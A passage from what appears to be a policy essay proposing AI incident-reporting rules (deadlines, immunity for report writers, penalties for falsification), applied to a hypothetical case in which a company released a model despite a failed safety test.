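2. Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, the company sends a notice of what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger continues.
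3. Within 30 days it sends a full report on the sequence of events, the safeguards that failed, every earlier test or alert that pointed to the failure, and the roles of the staff who received those results. It states what it does not know.
4. It may correct an honest error within 30 days of filing, without penalty, unless it already knows that someone has found the error.
5. Prosecutors may not use the report against the individual who wrote it, except to prove that the writer lied in it. The company has no such protection, and existing records remain available against everyone.
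6. The safety office may warn people at risk. It sends the report to the attorney general if outsiders have suffered harm or if there is evidence of deliberate concealment.
7. A court reduces the penalty for the underlying breach if the report was prompt and complete.
8. Anyone who knowingly falsifies a report, or knowingly keeps a required fact out of it, commits a crime.

The first clause would have changed the case most, because the state would have known about the failed safeguard months before the user exploited it. But a company might respond to the clause by designing tests that are easy to pass, so the safety office would need outside evaluators to repeat some of them.

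| Person | What they would have reported | What prosecutors could use |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | The failed test, to the safety officer; if nobody acted, to the safety office | Her test records, but not a report she wrote herself |
| The safety officer | The release despite the failed test, then the incident notice and the full report | The report, only if she lied in it |
| The manager who approved the release | His decision and when he saw the result, to the safety officer | His emails, other people's testimony, and any lie he told the safety officer |
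| Company X | All of the reports, through the safety officer | Everything, with a lower civil penalty if the reports were complete |

The manager could refuse to answer the safety officer, though he might lose his job for it. The company would still have to report, but it could do so without a confession, because the engineer's records would contain the test result and the manager's email would show when he received it.

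Suppose he had instead told the safety officer that the model had passed every test. Her report would have been false, but she would have committed no offence, and she could have added the test during the correction period once the engineer told her about it. He would have had no such protection, and the eighth clause would not have required prosecutors to prove that the model harmed anyone.
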